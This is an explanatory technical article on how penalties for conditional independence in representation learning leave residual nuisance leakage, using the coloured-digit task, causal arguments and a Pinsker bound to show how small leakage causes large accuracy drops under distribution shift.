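# Imperfect conditional-independence constraints in representation learning: how residual nuisance information brings back spurious features

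## Nuisance variables, shortcuts and the penalties meant to remove them

A classifier is a program that predicts a label for an input, such as the name of the animal in a photograph. Training adjusts the program until its predictions match the known labels of many examples. It can use any pattern that improves the match, including patterns that exist only because of how the data was collected. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give the example of cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a classifier can succeed on them by labelling green scenes "cow" and beige scenes "camel", but it then fails on a cow on a beach.

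A nuisance variable is associated with the label in the training data, but that association may change when the model is used. A spurious feature, or shortcut, is a part of the input that carries the nuisance and predicts the label only while the training association holds. In a photo of an animal, the animal's shape is a stable feature, since its relation to the label stays the same whatever the scenery. Shortcuts occur in most kinds of model. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) notes that they can look different in convolutional networks and vision transformers, two common designs for image models. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) applies the same split between stable and spurious factors to reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during its training.

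A common remedy is to penalize the model during training when its internal representation depends on the nuisance variable. In practice, the penalty often reduces this dependence without removing it, and what remains can still be harmful.

Five letters describe the set-up. Y is the label, Z the nuisance and X the input. From X the model computes a vector of numbers, the representation R, and a final predictor turns R into the prediction Ŷ. Anything about Z that reaches Ŷ has to pass through R, which is why the penalties usually act there. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, give the changing association an exact form. They consider a family of distributions

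p_D(y, z, x) = p(y) · p_D(z | y) · p(x | z, y)

in which only the middle factor differs from one member D to the next. Each label stays as common as before, and a given label and nuisance produce the same sort of images as before. What changes is how often each value of the nuisance accompanies each label.

### The two-colour digit task

Arjovsky and colleagues built a test of this kind from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by colouring each digit red or green. Puli and colleagues use a simpler version with only the digits 0 and 1 and a single training set. The digit's shape gives the right label 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of training cases but only 10% of cases in the reversal test, which is an evaluation on data where the association between nuisance and label has weakened or flipped. Here Z is the colour, X is the coloured image, and shape is the stable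 feature.

A model trained only to predict well would follow colour because colour is right more often than shape when the two disagree. Suppose that shape and colour make their errors independently once the label is fixed. They then indicate the same label in 70% of training images (both right in 67.5%, both wrong in 2.5%), so the choice between them matters only in the other 30%. Only colour is right in 22.5% of all images, and only shape is right in 7.5%. The most accurate rule therefore always follows colour and scores 90%. Under reversal the same rule scores 10%, well below chance. A rule that followed shape would score 75% in both cases.

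Trained networks behave as the arithmetic predicts. Puli and colleagues trained one in the ordinary way and measured 90% accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution and 10% when the relationship between colour and label was reversed. The original task has two training sets, in which colour disagrees with the label in 10% and 20% of cases. On that task, Arjovsky and colleagues measured 87.4% and 17.1%.

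Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced that original task to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, so that they could solve for the best predictor exactly. The two labels are +1 and −1. The predictor with the lowest squared error in training outputs 0.89 when both bits indicate +1, and −0.31 when shape indicates +1 and colour −1, so its sign always follows colour. Under reversal its loss is 0.985, higher than the 0.375 for a predictor that uses shape alone and the 0.5 for one that always outputs zero.

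In this task colour is the better predictor, so a model that minimizes training loss has to use it. But models can also learn to use a shortcut that adds no information about the label. Puli (2024), in *Unlocking AI outside the training distribution*, studied a linear model on data where the stable feature fully determines the label. Ordinary training still produced a model whose accuracy was 100% in training and below 40% once the shortcut's association with the label flipped. Puli attributes this to standard training's bias toward large margins, meaning predictions far from the decision boundary.

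### Measuring dependence

R and Z are marginally independent when p(r, z) = p(r) · p(z) for all values of r and z, which means that R carries no information about Z over the whole population. Label-conditional independence, written R ⟂ Z | Y, requires that p(r, z | y) = p(r | y) · p(z | y) for all values of r and z and every label y that occurs. Among images with the same label, knowing R then doesn't change the odds of red and green.

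Both of these either hold or fail, and a penalty needs an amount. Information theory supplies one. The entropy of Z,

H(Z) = Σ p(z) · log₂(1/p(z)),

measures uncertainty in bits. If red and green are equally common, colour has an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once the label is known. In the digit task each label comes with a 90/10 split of colours, so H(Z | Y) is 0.469 bits.

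Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty: I(R; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | R). *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory* (2018) explains it with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. It is the information about Alice's message that Bob gains from the signal he hears. Conditional mutual information is the same drop for somebody who already knows the label:

I(R; Z | Y) = H(Z | Y) − H(Z | R, Y).

This quantity is the conditional leakage of R, the information R gives about the nuisance beyond what the label gives. It is zero exactly when R ⟂ Z | Y holds, a standard result that Guo, Yeung and Guo (2026) use as a starting point in *Characterizations of Conditional Mutual Independence*. *The Information Complexity of Decision Trees* (2026) states the general rule that the information learnt is at most the uncertainty, so no representation in the digit task can leak more than 0.469 bits.

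The table gives these amounts, in bits, for four possible representations, along with the accuracy of the best predictor that could be trained on each.

| What R contains | I(R; Y) | I(R; Z) | I(R; Z \| Y) | Accuracy in training | Accuracy under reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Shape | 0.189 | 0.119 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| Colour | 0.531 | 1 | 0.469 | 90% | 10% |
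| Shape and colour | 0.601 | 1 | 0.469 | 90% | 10% |

Shape contains no colour, but its row shows 0.119 bits of information about colour because both are correlated with the label. That information vanishes once the label is fixed. In the last two rows, a colour-based model gains only 0.070 bits from shape, and none of its decisions change.

A penalty has to apply to the whole vector R, because checking its coordinates one at a time can miss leakage. Guo and colleagues point out that variables can be independent in pairs without being jointly independent. Suppose one coordinate is a fair coin flip and another records whether the coin matches the colour. Neither coordinate alone reveals anything about colour, but together they reveal it completely. If the conditional leakage of R is zero, so is that of any Ŷ computed from R, because processing can't add information.

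### The penalized objective

Most of the methods fit one template. Training minimizes

E[ℓ(Ŷ, Y)] + λ · D̂(R, Z | Y),

where the first term is the prediction loss, D̂ is an estimate of the dependence between R and Z given Y, and λ is the penalty weight. For marginal independence, the "| Y" drops out.

A penalty is a softened constraint. Arjovsky and colleagues require the best predictor on top of R to be the same in every training environment, which is a different condition from R ⟂ Z | Y. Enforcing it exactly would have meant solving a separate optimization problem inside each constraint, so they added it to the loss as a penalty with weight λ. They argue that, with a linear predictor, the solutions approach those of the constrained problem as λ grows without limit. At any finite λ, training can accept some dependence in exchange for better predictions.

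In the digit task, that trade can favour keeping some colour information even when dependence is measured perfectly. Let D̂ be the exact conditional leakage, and let the loss be the log loss in bits, whose lowest achievable value is H(Y | R). Shape alone has a loss of 0.811 and no leakage. Shape and colour together have a loss of 0.399 and a leakage of 0.469, so at λ = 1 their total is 0.868, which is worse than shape alone. If R instead contains the shape and a blurred copy of the colour that is right 90% of the time, the loss is 0.567 and the leakage is 0.211, and the total of 0.778 is lower than both. The blurred copy still agrees with the label in 82% of training images, more often than shape does, so the best predictor follows it and scores 18% under reversal. At λ = 2, the blurred copy adds a penalty of 0.422 bits and lowers the loss by only 0.245, so shape alone has the lower total.

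Puli and colleagues did set λ to 1 in all their experiments, but they first broke the association between nuisance and label, which removes the main benefit of keeping the colour. When they broke it by reweighting the training images, their model reached 75% accuracy under reversal, the highest possible from shape alone. When they used a generative model to produce new images, it reached 68%.

Methods differ mainly in how they compute D̂. Adversarial methods train a critic, a second model trained to detect dependence between R and Z, and penalize the main model when the critic succeeds. Mutual-information methods estimate the number of bits itself, for instance from how much more probable the observed combinations of R and Z are than under independence. The two approaches overlap in the work of Puli and colleagues, who estimate this probability ratio with a critic. Kernel and distance methods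 compare the distribution of R, or of the prediction, across values of Z and penalize the gap. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) uses one such measure, the maximum mean discrepancy. With two labels and two nuisance values, its conditional penalty is the gap among cases with label 0 plus the gap among cases with label 1.

The idea has several roots. Work on domain adaptation, which carries a model from one source of data to another, looked for representations with the same distribution in every source. Arjovsky and colleagues object that this can enforce the wrong invariance, because the stable feature may itself be more common in one source than in another. In fairness research, Z is a protected attribute such as sex or race. Veitch and colleagues note that this field calls marginal independence of the prediction from Z "demographic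 parity" and label-conditional independence "equalized odds". A third line of work, invariant causal prediction, searched for a subset of the input variables whose prediction errors had the same distribution everywhere. The search assumed variables with a causal meaning, which pixels lack, and the computation it required grew exponentially with the number of variables. Learned representations were introduced partly to avoid these two problems.

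### How a penalty can fall short

A penalized model may still fail under reversal for three different reasons, and each needs a different repair.

Sometimes the penalty targets the wrong condition, and a larger λ does not correct this. Veitch and colleagues warn that the marginal and conditional versions are generally incompatible, and that the mismatched one may fail to produce the desired invariance or may remove more information than necessary. In the digit task, a marginal penalty would penalize a model for its 0.119 bits even if it used only shape. Kamath and colleagues found a starker case with a different condition, the one Arjovsky and colleagues use in practice, which considers only linear predictors on top of R. In their two-bit task, shape is wrong 10% of the time, and colour is wrong 20% or 25% of the time in training. The predictor that met the linear condition exactly, with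 unlimited data, had a loss of 0.38 under reversal, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for shape alone.

The record of the nuisance may also be poor. Puli and colleagues trained a pneumonia classifier on chest X-rays from two sources, with 90% of the pneumonia cases from one and 90% of the healthy cases from the other, then tested it with the proportions swapped. Scanners leave traces across the whole image, but datasets rarely record such factors, so the researchers used the border of each image, outside the lungs, as a stand-in for Z. Test accuracy rose from 37% to 61%, where guessing gives 50%. However, independence from the border doesn't guarantee independence from all the traces the scanner leaves on the image of the lungs.

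The main concern here is the remaining case, in which the condition is right and the record of Z is good, but training ends with the condition only approximately met. The dependence that survives is residual leakage. It can result from a finite λ, as in the blurred-colour example, from an estimate D̂ that is too low, or from an optimizer that stops early. Something similar happens with other invariance conditions. On the original digit task, the penalized model of Arjovsky and colleagues scored 66.9% under reversal, much better than 17.1%, but a model given only grey images scored 73.0%. They observed that their model was not perfectly invariant and suspected that it produced too few extreme outputs to estimate the small differences that remained.

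More data might not always close such gaps. Invariant methods don't always help, and *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that they can fail even when the data are sufficient to identify the stable feature, assuming that a certain search problem is computationally hard. The paper constructs tasks in which an exhaustive search would find the stable feature from a moderate number of examples, but no algorithm that runs in a reasonable time could find it even approximately. These are worst cases built for a proof, and it is unclear how often ordinary images or text resemble them.

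## Which independence condition to impose, and what it guarantees when it holds

The first choice in designing a penalty is which independence condition to target. Researchers have proposed four. Marginal independence (R ⟂ Z) and label-conditional independence (R ⟂ Z | Y) apply to the training data as they stand. The other two apply to an altered version of the data in which label and nuisance are unrelated. Puli and colleagues call this version the nuisance-randomized distribution and define it as

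q(y, z, x) = p(y) · p(z) · p(x | z, y).

Everything except the association stays as it was in training. In the digit task, half of the images with each label are red under q.

A representation R is "uncorrelating" if Y ⟂ Z | R under q, which means that the nuisance Z adds no information about the label Y once R is known. Joint independence is stricter and requires (Y, R) ⟂ Z under q. The table shows which of these conditions three representations from the digit task meet.

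| What R contains | R ⟂ Z | R ⟂ Z \| Y | Y ⟂ Z \| R, under q | (Y, R) ⟂ Z, under q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Colour | no | no | yes | no |
| Shape and colour | no | no | yes | no |

Colour is uncorrelating because, if R already contains the colour, learning it again adds nothing about the label. This is harmless under q, where colour doesn't predict the label and a predictor fitted to q ignores it. On the original training data, the same condition would do damage, because it would exclude shape while allowing any representation that includes colour. Shape would fail the condition there because colour adds 0.412 bits of information about the label when only the shape is known.

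The columns for label-conditional and joint independence always agree. Label-conditional independence means that p(r | y, z) doesn't vary with z. Since p(x | z, y) is the same throughout the family of distributions, so is p(r | y, z), and a representation that meets the condition in training also meets it under q. Y and Z are independent under q by construction, so the representation also satisfies joint independence there. This argument requires every nuisance value to occur with every label. The two conditions differ only when they hold approximately, because reweighting changes how much each violation counts.

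### Confounding, selection and the direction of cause

Veitch and colleagues choose between marginal and label-conditional independence by asking how the association between label and nuisance arose. They start from a requirement on individual cases. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if its output would have been the same had the nuisance been different and all else equal:

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′,

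where X(z) is the input that would have existed with the nuisance set to z. Ordinary data contain only one version of each input, so nobody can check this directly. However, a causal diagram of the data implies independences that every counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy, and a penalty can target those.

In one of their examples, the input causes the label, since readers vote a product review helpful or not based on its text. The nuisance is the review's sentiment. Suppose that people who review books are more upbeat than other reviewers, and that book buyers are readier to vote reviews helpful. The type of product is then a confounder, a common cause of sentiment and votes. If writing quality doesn't depend on sentiment or product, a predictor that uses only writing quality satisfies R ⟂ Z. It doesn't satisfy R ⟂ Z | Y, because holding the label fixed creates an association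 between writing quality and sentiment. A badly written review that was still voted helpful probably owes its votes to book buyers, so it is more likely than other helpful reviews to be upbeat.

In another example, the label causes the input. A reviewer's star rating for a film shapes the text of the review, and the nuisance is the film's genre. If fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings than fans of horror, praise is more common in reviews of romantic comedies. Among reviews with the same rating, praise is equally common in both genres, provided the genre doesn't itself affect the words of praise, so the right condition is R ⟂ Z | Y.

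An association can also come from selection, when the label and nuisance both affect whether a case enters the dataset. For example, a collection limited to films with at least 100 reviews might include most romantic comedies but only the excellent horror films. When the input causes the label and the association comes from selection alone, Veitch and colleagues again derive R ⟂ Z | Y, assuming the association is "purely spurious", meaning that given Z and the part of the input unaffected by Z, the rest of the input adds no information about Y.

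They also prove that the best counterfactually invariant predictor in training remains the best such predictor in new domains where the confounding or selection differs but the label frequencies don't. For the confounded case, where marginal independence is the right condition, the proof also assumes that the confounder and the stable features affect the label additively. If the two interact, the relation between the stable features and the label can change from one domain to the next.

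*DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2025) extends the setting in which the label causes the input. Its Standard Anti-Causal Model allows for mediators, which are variables that the label affects and that in turn affect the input. In one simulation, the label is the rotation angle of an ellipsoid, and the angle also influences the ellipsoid's position, size and brightness. If a designer wants the model to predict the angle from the rotated shape alone, these mediators must also be treated as nuisances. With W for the mediators, the condition becomes Ŷ ⟂ (W, Z) | Y.

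Kavak and colleagues prove that this condition removes both the effect that runs through W and the spurious effect that runs through Z. The argument for the spurious effect is short. Imagine setting the label to y₁ in every case, and compare the predictions for cases whose actual label was y₁ with those for cases whose actual label was y₀. Any difference must come from their different mix of nuisance values, and it equals

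Σ P(ŷ | y₁, z) · [p(z | y₁) − p(z | y₀)],

with the sum over z. Under the condition, P(ŷ | y₁, z) is just P(ŷ | y₁), which doesn't depend on z and comes out of the sum. What remains is 1 − 1 = 0. The designer doesn't have to work out which nuisances are mediators, since the condition treats them all alike, and can leave a mediator out of the condition if its influence is welcome.

### Why one prediction can't satisfy both conditions

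Veitch and colleagues don't prove their claim that marginal and label-conditional independence are generally incompatible, but for two labels the proof takes a few lines. Suppose that Y and Z are associated and that R satisfies both conditions. Pick any set of values that R might take. Let α be the probability that R falls in this set when Y = 1, and β the probability when Y = 0. By label-conditional independence, neither depends on Z. Among cases with nuisance value z, R therefore falls in the set with probability

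β + (α − β) · P(Y = 1 | Z = z).

Marginal independence requires this number to be the same for every z. But P(Y = 1 | Z = z) differs between at least two values of z, because Y and Z are associated, so α must equal β. The same argument applies to every set of values of R, so R has the same distribution under both labels and carries no information about Y. The argument also holds for a prediction Ŷ in place of R, so no informative prediction satisfies both conditions. A linear version of this conflict limits the methods that erase a nuisance after training.

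The proof works only when there are exactly two labels. Suppose instead that there are four, each a pair of independent bits (A, B), and that Z = A and R = B. Then R is independent of Z, both overall and given the label, yet it still gives one of the label's two bits.

In the digit task, α is 0.75 and β is 0.25 for the shape of a 1. Green images carry the label 1 in 90% of cases and red images in 10%, so the shape is a 1 in 70% of green images and 30% of red ones. A model can meet the marginal condition only by using colour to cancel this difference. For example, it can follow the shape except in two-sevenths of the green images shaped like a 1 and two-sevenths of the red images shaped like a 0, where it predicts the opposite. It then predicts 1 for half of the images of each colour. Its training accuracy is 56%, the highest possible for a prediction independent of colour, compared with 75%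 for shape alone. Under reversal it scores 79%, but only because its use of colour now happens to favour the correct label, so its accuracy still depends on the association that the penalty was meant to make irrelevant.

This might explain an odd result in experiments by Veitch and colleagues. They used real product reviews, with the product's category as the label and sentiment as the nuisance, and swapped positive adjectives for negative ones and vice versa. The marginal penalty made predictions more sensitive to these swaps. The label-conditional penalty, which suits this causal direction because the category affects the text, made them less sensitive. When the label was instead the number of helpful votes, which the text causes, the marginal penalty was the one that kept accuracy steady as the association between label and nuisance changed.

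Marginal independence can also hold when the conditional leakage is as large as possible. Let Y and Z be independent fair bits, and let R = Y xor Z, which is 0 when the bits are equal and 1 when they differ. R is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of Z, so I(R; Z) = 0. But given Y, R determines Z, so I(R; Z | Y) = H(Z | Y) = 1 bit. The uncorrelating condition also fails because, given R, Z determines Y.

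With fair bits, R is useless for predicting Y. If Z is instead 0 in 90% of cases, and still independent of Y, then R remains exactly independent of Z but equals Y in 90% of cases. If Z later becomes 1 in 90% of cases, the accuracy of the prediction Ŷ = R drops from 90% to 10%. The label and the nuisance are independent throughout, so balancing the data wouldn't have exposed the problem.

### Reweighting the training data

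Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, combine a marginal penalty with reweighting. They study data in which label and nuisance both cause the input, where a marginal penalty on the raw data would be a mistake. They assume that the label affects the input only through some stable part X*, and that some function, unknown in advance, could recover X* from the input. Each training example gets the weight

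p(y) · p(z) / p(y, z),

which turns averages over the training data into averages under q. In the digit task, an image whose colour agrees with its label gets a weight of 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56, and an image whose colour disagrees gets 0.25/0.05 = 5. No weight can help if some pairing of label and nuisance never occurs.

Makar and colleagues prove that the best predictor under q depends only on X*. It is also the best among predictors whose expected loss is the same for every association between label and nuisance. Weighting would therefore be enough with unlimited data, but with limited data it makes the estimates unstable because a few examples carry much of the total weight (in the digit task, a tenth of the images carries half). The penalty is meant to reduce this instability. Since X* is independent of Z under q, penalizing the dependence between R and Z in the weighted data narrows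 the choice of models without excluding the right one. In the unweighted data, the same penalty would push the model away from X*.

The exclusive-or representation would still pass this penalty, but not if R determines the label without error. Y is then a function of R, so anything independent of R is also independent of Y and R together. Makar and colleagues make such an assumption to bound the loss. If the label is a function of R, and a measure of the gap between R's distributions for the two nuisance values is at most τ under q, then the loss on any distribution in the family exceeds the loss under q by at most 2τ, so it can't rise at all when τ = 0. The bound also requires a technical condition on the loss. The digit task doesn't satisfy the assumption about R, since the shape sometimes indicates the wrong label.

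### The guarantee for uncorrelating representations

In some data every feature is a mixture of label and nuisance, and no function of the input recovers a clean X*. Puli and colleagues illustrate this with a family of normal distributions. Writing N(m, v) for a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, they let

y ~ N(0, 1), z ~ N(a·y, 0.5), x₁ ~ N(y − z, 1.5), x₂ ~ N(y + z, 0.5).

The members of the family differ only in the number a, which sets the association between label and nuisance. At a = 0 the two are unrelated, which gives the nuisance-randomized distribution. The label is now a quantity instead of a class, so the table gives each predictor's mean squared error. Always guessing the average label, zero, gives an error of 1.

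| Features in the predictor | Fitted at | a = 1 | a = 0 | a = −1 | a = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂, weighted freely | a = 1 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 3.10 |
| x₁ and x₂, weighted freely | a = 0 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 1.21 |
| x₁ only | a = 0 | 1.22 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| x₂ only | a = 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 6.50 |
| The sum x₁ + x₂ | any a | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Randomizing the nuisance helps but doesn't solve the problem. The predictor fitted at a = 0 gives x₂ more weight than x₁ because x₂ is less noisy, so its output is 0.70·y + 0.17·z plus noise. At a = 0 the z term adds only a little noise, and keeping it lowers the error from 0.33 to 0.30. At a = −4 the same term pushes predictions strongly in the wrong direction, and the predictor does worse than guessing.

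The nuisance z cancels in the sum x₁ + x₂, leaving 2y plus noise. Puli and colleagues distinguish the sum from x₁ or x₂ alone by checking whether also knowing z would improve the estimate of y. Adding z to x₁ gives a better estimate than x₁ alone, so x₁ isn't uncorrelating, and x₂ fails in the same way. The sum is uncorrelating because z doesn't improve the estimate once the sum is known.

The theorem applies to any uncorrelating representation R and to the predictor q(y | r), the probability of each label given R under q. On every member p_D of the family, this predictor's expected log loss is no higher than that of always predicting the label frequencies p(y).

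Because R is uncorrelating, q(y | r) = q(y | r, z) for any z that can occur together with r, so the nuisance adds no information about y once r is known.

Bayes' rule, and the independence of Y and Z under q, then give

q(y | r, z) = p(y) · p(r | y, z) / m(r | z), where m(r | z) = Σ p(y′) · p(r | y′, z),

with the sum over all labels y′. Everything on the right is the same in every member of the family, so the predictor contains no trace of the association seen in training.

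Next, compare the predictor with guessing on the test distribution p_D. The improvement in log loss is the average of log [q(y | r) / p(y)], which by the previous step equals the average of

log [p(r | y, z) / m(r | z)].

Finally, hold y and z fixed and average over r. In every member, r follows p(r | y, z), so the result is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from m(r | z) to p(r | y, z), a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is never negative. The total improvement is

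E[KL(p(r | y, z) ‖ m(r | z))],

where the average runs over the pairs of y and z that occur in p_D. The test distribution decides how often each pair counts, but none of the terms can fall below zero.

In the digit task with R as shape, the divergence is 0.189 bits for every pair, so the predictor beats guessing by 0.189 bits under any association. A predictor that learned colour from the training data has a log loss of 3.0 bits when the association is reversed, compared with 1 bit for guessing.

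The guarantee assumes that the label frequencies stay the same, or that the designer knows the new ones and can reweight for them. It also applies only to a predictor fitted under q. For example, colour alone is an uncorrelating representation, but a predictor fitted on it with the original training data would fail badly.

The guarantee also concerns log loss, and accuracy can still fall below chance. In one example, two labels are equally common and F is a binary feature. When z = 0, F is 1 in 90% of cases with label 1 and in 60% of cases with label 0. When z = 1, F is 0 in 90% of cases with label 0 and in 60% of cases with label 1. The pair (F, Z) is uncorrelating because it contains Z, and the most likely label under q is always the value of F. If nearly all label-0 cases now have z = 0 and nearly all label-1 cases have z = 1, the predictor is right only about 40% of the time, although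 its log loss of about 0.92 bits is still better than guessing.

### What joint independence adds and what it costs

Joint independence rules out this failure. It implies that p(r | y, z) = p(r | y), so the joint distribution of R and Y is p(y) · p(r | y) in every member of the family. Any predictor that uses only R therefore has the same accuracy on every member, and the same expected loss under any loss function. The improvement over guessing in the theorem becomes I(R; Y), which is also the same for every member. As Puli and colleagues point out, a jointly independent representation that is as informative as possible about the label under q is therefore the best such representation on every member.

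Puli and colleagues also had a practical reason to prefer joint independence. In the Gaussian family, the difference x₂ − x₁ equals 2z plus noise. It is uncorrelating because it is unrelated to the label under q, but this also makes it useless for prediction. They computed the penalized objective for all weighted sums of x₁ and x₂ at λ = 20. The best value was at x₁ + x₂, but x₂ − x₁ was a local optimum. Near that point, adding a little information about the label increases the penalty by more than it improves the prediction, so training can get stuck there. Joint independence excludes x₂ − x₁ because it depends on z, so their experiments used a penalty on joint dependence.

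The drawback of joint independence is that R cannot contain the nuisance, even when the nuisance would help the model interpret something else. Puli and colleagues construct a case in which a feature matches the label 90% of the time when z is negative and is a coin flip otherwise. A model that uses both the feature and the sign of z can tell when the feature is informative, and it reaches 70% accuracy under q. A jointly independent representation must have the same distribution, given the label, for both signs of z. When z is positive, the input carries no information about the label, so the representation must be equally uninformative when z is negative, which leaves it at 50% accuracy.

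Veitch and colleagues give an even simpler example, in which the input is 1 only if the label and nuisance are both 1. An input of 1 means the label is 1, however the label and nuisance are associated, but the only counterfactually invariant predictor is a constant. If the goal is accuracy when that association changes, an uncorrelating representation can therefore be the better choice, despite its weaker guarantee.

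### Individual predictions

None of the four conditions ensures counterfactual invariance. Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that no set of independences bounds how often a binary prediction would change if somebody altered Z.

Their argument starts with a binary nuisance Z and a binary prediction Ŷ. Each case is then one of four types, in which the prediction is always 0, always 1, a copy of Z, or the reverse of Z. The data show only how often each prediction occurs for each value of Z. Suppose that half of the predictions are 0 when Z = 0 and half are 0 when Z = 1, so that Ŷ ⟂ Z. The population might be half "always 0" and half "always 1" cases, so that changing Z would change no prediction. It might also be half copies and half reversals, so that changing Z would change every prediction. Both populations produce the same data. The second population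 is the exclusive-or again, with a hidden fair bit in place of the label. The same construction works within each label, so label-conditional independence gives no better protection.

Independence alone doesn't limit how often altering Z changes the prediction, but lopsided prediction frequencies do. If 90% of predictions are 0 for both values of Z, then altering Z leaves the prediction unchanged in at least 80% of cases.

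Fawkes and Evans also show that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, a function is counterfactually invariant only if Z affects none of its inputs. If Z affects every input, only constant functions qualify. "Almost all" means that picking the model's probabilities at random would practically never produce an exception, but real mechanisms aren't random in this way. Veitch and colleagues built an exception for one of their experiments by attaching one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the", depending on Z. Z changes those words, but a function that ignores the suffixes is still exactly invariant.

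Conditional independence gives a guarantee about groups of cases. Fawkes and Evans call a predictor distributionally invariant if changing Z would leave the proportion of each prediction the same within each group of similar cases. They prove that this is equivalent to conditional independence when the variables that define the groups account for all of the non-causal association between Z and the prediction. Where the label causes the input, the label can serve as the grouping variable. Moving every cow to a beach would then not change the proportion of cows that the model labels "cow", though it might change which cows those are. This guarantee is enough for a reversal test, which measures accuracy, because accuracy depends only on these proportions.

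Independence doesn't ensure that individuals are treated the same regardless of Z, for example that an applicant's sex makes no difference to the decision on that applicant. Checking this requires pairs of inputs that differ only in Z, which Veitch and colleagues had in their suffix experiment. With the label-conditional penalty, swapping the suffix changed as few as 1.4% of predictions. With the marginal penalty the lowest figure was 2.8%, and the penalty weights strong enough to improve invariance also hurt accuracy. So the penalty brought individual predictions close to invariance here, even though independence can hold without it. One likely reason is that a simple shortcut pushes most predictions in the same direction, whereas the worst case of Fawkes and Evans requires equal numbers of changes in both directions.

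## How a small violation becomes a large error

The guarantees of an independence condition assume that it holds exactly, but training usually satisfies it only approximately. A small leakage of nuisance information into the representation can cause a much larger error, because the error grows roughly as the square root of the leakage. Cutting the leakage to a hundredth may therefore cut the error only to a tenth.

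Natural logarithms simplify the algebra and give information in nats instead of bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the most that colour can leak in the digit task, 0.469 bits, is 0.325 nats.

### Following colour on a fraction of the images

Suppose a predictor for the two-colour digit task follows colour on a random fraction of images and shape on the rest. Let q now stand for that fraction. The representation R is the prediction Ŷ, so it doesn't record which rule produced it.

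The predictor follows colour with probability q and is otherwise right 75% of the time. When colour agrees with the label, following it always gives the right answer, so accuracy is 0.75 + 0.25q. When colour disagrees, following it always gives the wrong answer, so accuracy is 0.75 − 0.75q. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of training images and 10% of reversed ones, so overall accuracy is 0.75 + 0.15q in training and 0.75 − 0.65q under reversal.

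| q | I(Ŷ; Z \| Y), nats | Share of the maximum | Accuracy in training | Accuracy under reversal | Points lost from 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0006 | 0.2% | 75.75% | 71.75% | 3.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.0023 | 0.7% | 76.5% | 68.5% | 6.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.0092 | 2.8% | 78% | 62% | 13 |
| 0.4 | 0.0370 | 11.4% | 81% | 49% | 26 |
| 1 | 0.325 | 100% | 90% | 10% | 65 |

In the first four rows, each doubling of q doubles the loss and roughly quadruples the leakage. At q = 0.4, the leakage is only about a ninth of the maximum, but the predictor is less accurate than chance under reversal. At q = 0.1, the leakage would be easy to overlook, since a probe that predicts colour from the label and the predictor's output would be no more accurate than one that uses only the label.

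The quadrupling follows from how mutual information behaves near zero. Within each label, the two colours have accuracies that differ by exactly q. When q is small, the leakage is approximately

0.9 · 0.1 · q² / (2 · 0.75 · 0.25) = 0.24q².

The error is proportional to q and the leakage to q², so the error is proportional to the square root of the leakage.

### An upper bound from Pinsker's inequality

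The square root also limits the error. By Pinsker's inequality, if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions is K nats, their probabilities for any event differ by at most √(K/2).

Let a(y, z) be the probability that the prediction is right for label y and nuisance z, and let a(y) be its average over z in the training data. Because p(x | z, y) is the same throughout the family of distributions, so is a(y, z). The accuracy on a test distribution p_D therefore differs from the training accuracy by

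Σ p(y) · p_D(z | y) · [a(y, z) − a(y)],

with the sum over y and z.

Pinsker's inequality bounds the absolute value of each bracket by √(K(y, z)/2), where K(y, z) is the KL divergence from p(ŷ | y) to p(ŷ | y, z). An average of square roots is at most the square root of the average, so the whole change is at most the square root of half the average K on the test distribution.

The training average of K(y, z) is exactly I(Ŷ; Z | Y). If no pairing of label and nuisance becomes more than M times as common in the test data as in training, the test average is at most M times as large. This gives

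|change in accuracy| ≤ √(M · I(Ŷ; Z | Y) / 2).

Since Ŷ is computed from R, the bound also holds with I(R; Z | Y) in place of I(Ŷ; Z | Y).

In the digit task M is 9, because the pairings that make up 10% of each label's images in training make up 90% under reversal. At q = 0.1 the bound allows accuracy to drop by 10.3 points, and it actually drops by 8, from 76.5% to 68.5%. At q = 0.2 the bound allows a drop of 20.4 points, and the actual drop is 16. These drops are close to the largest that the leakage allows, so no bound could replace the square root with a term that shrinks faster.

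The X-ray experiment of Puli and colleagues provides a rough check on real images. The ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 89% on held-out data from the training distribution to 37% when the two sources swapped roles. If it treats the two labels alike, it was right on 95.5% of images with the usual pairing of source and diagnosis and on 30.5% of the others, which implies a leakage of 0.12 nats in its predictions. The classifier trained with reweighting and a penalty scored 75% and 61% on the same two tests, which implies a leakage of 0.0067 nats. Training this way removed about 94% of the leakage but reduced the drop in accuracy by only 73%, from 52 points to 14. Scaling the original drop by the square root of the leakage would predict a drop of about 12 points. The match is approximate because the test set had only 400 images.

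### Why the rare group carries the damage

At q = 0.1, following colour raises accuracy by 2.5 points on images whose colour agrees with the label and lowers it by 7.5 points on images whose colour disagrees. Only a tenth of the training images disagree, so following colour raises overall training accuracy by 1.5 points. When the correlation is reversed, nine-tenths of the images disagree, and following colour lowers overall accuracy by 6.5 points.

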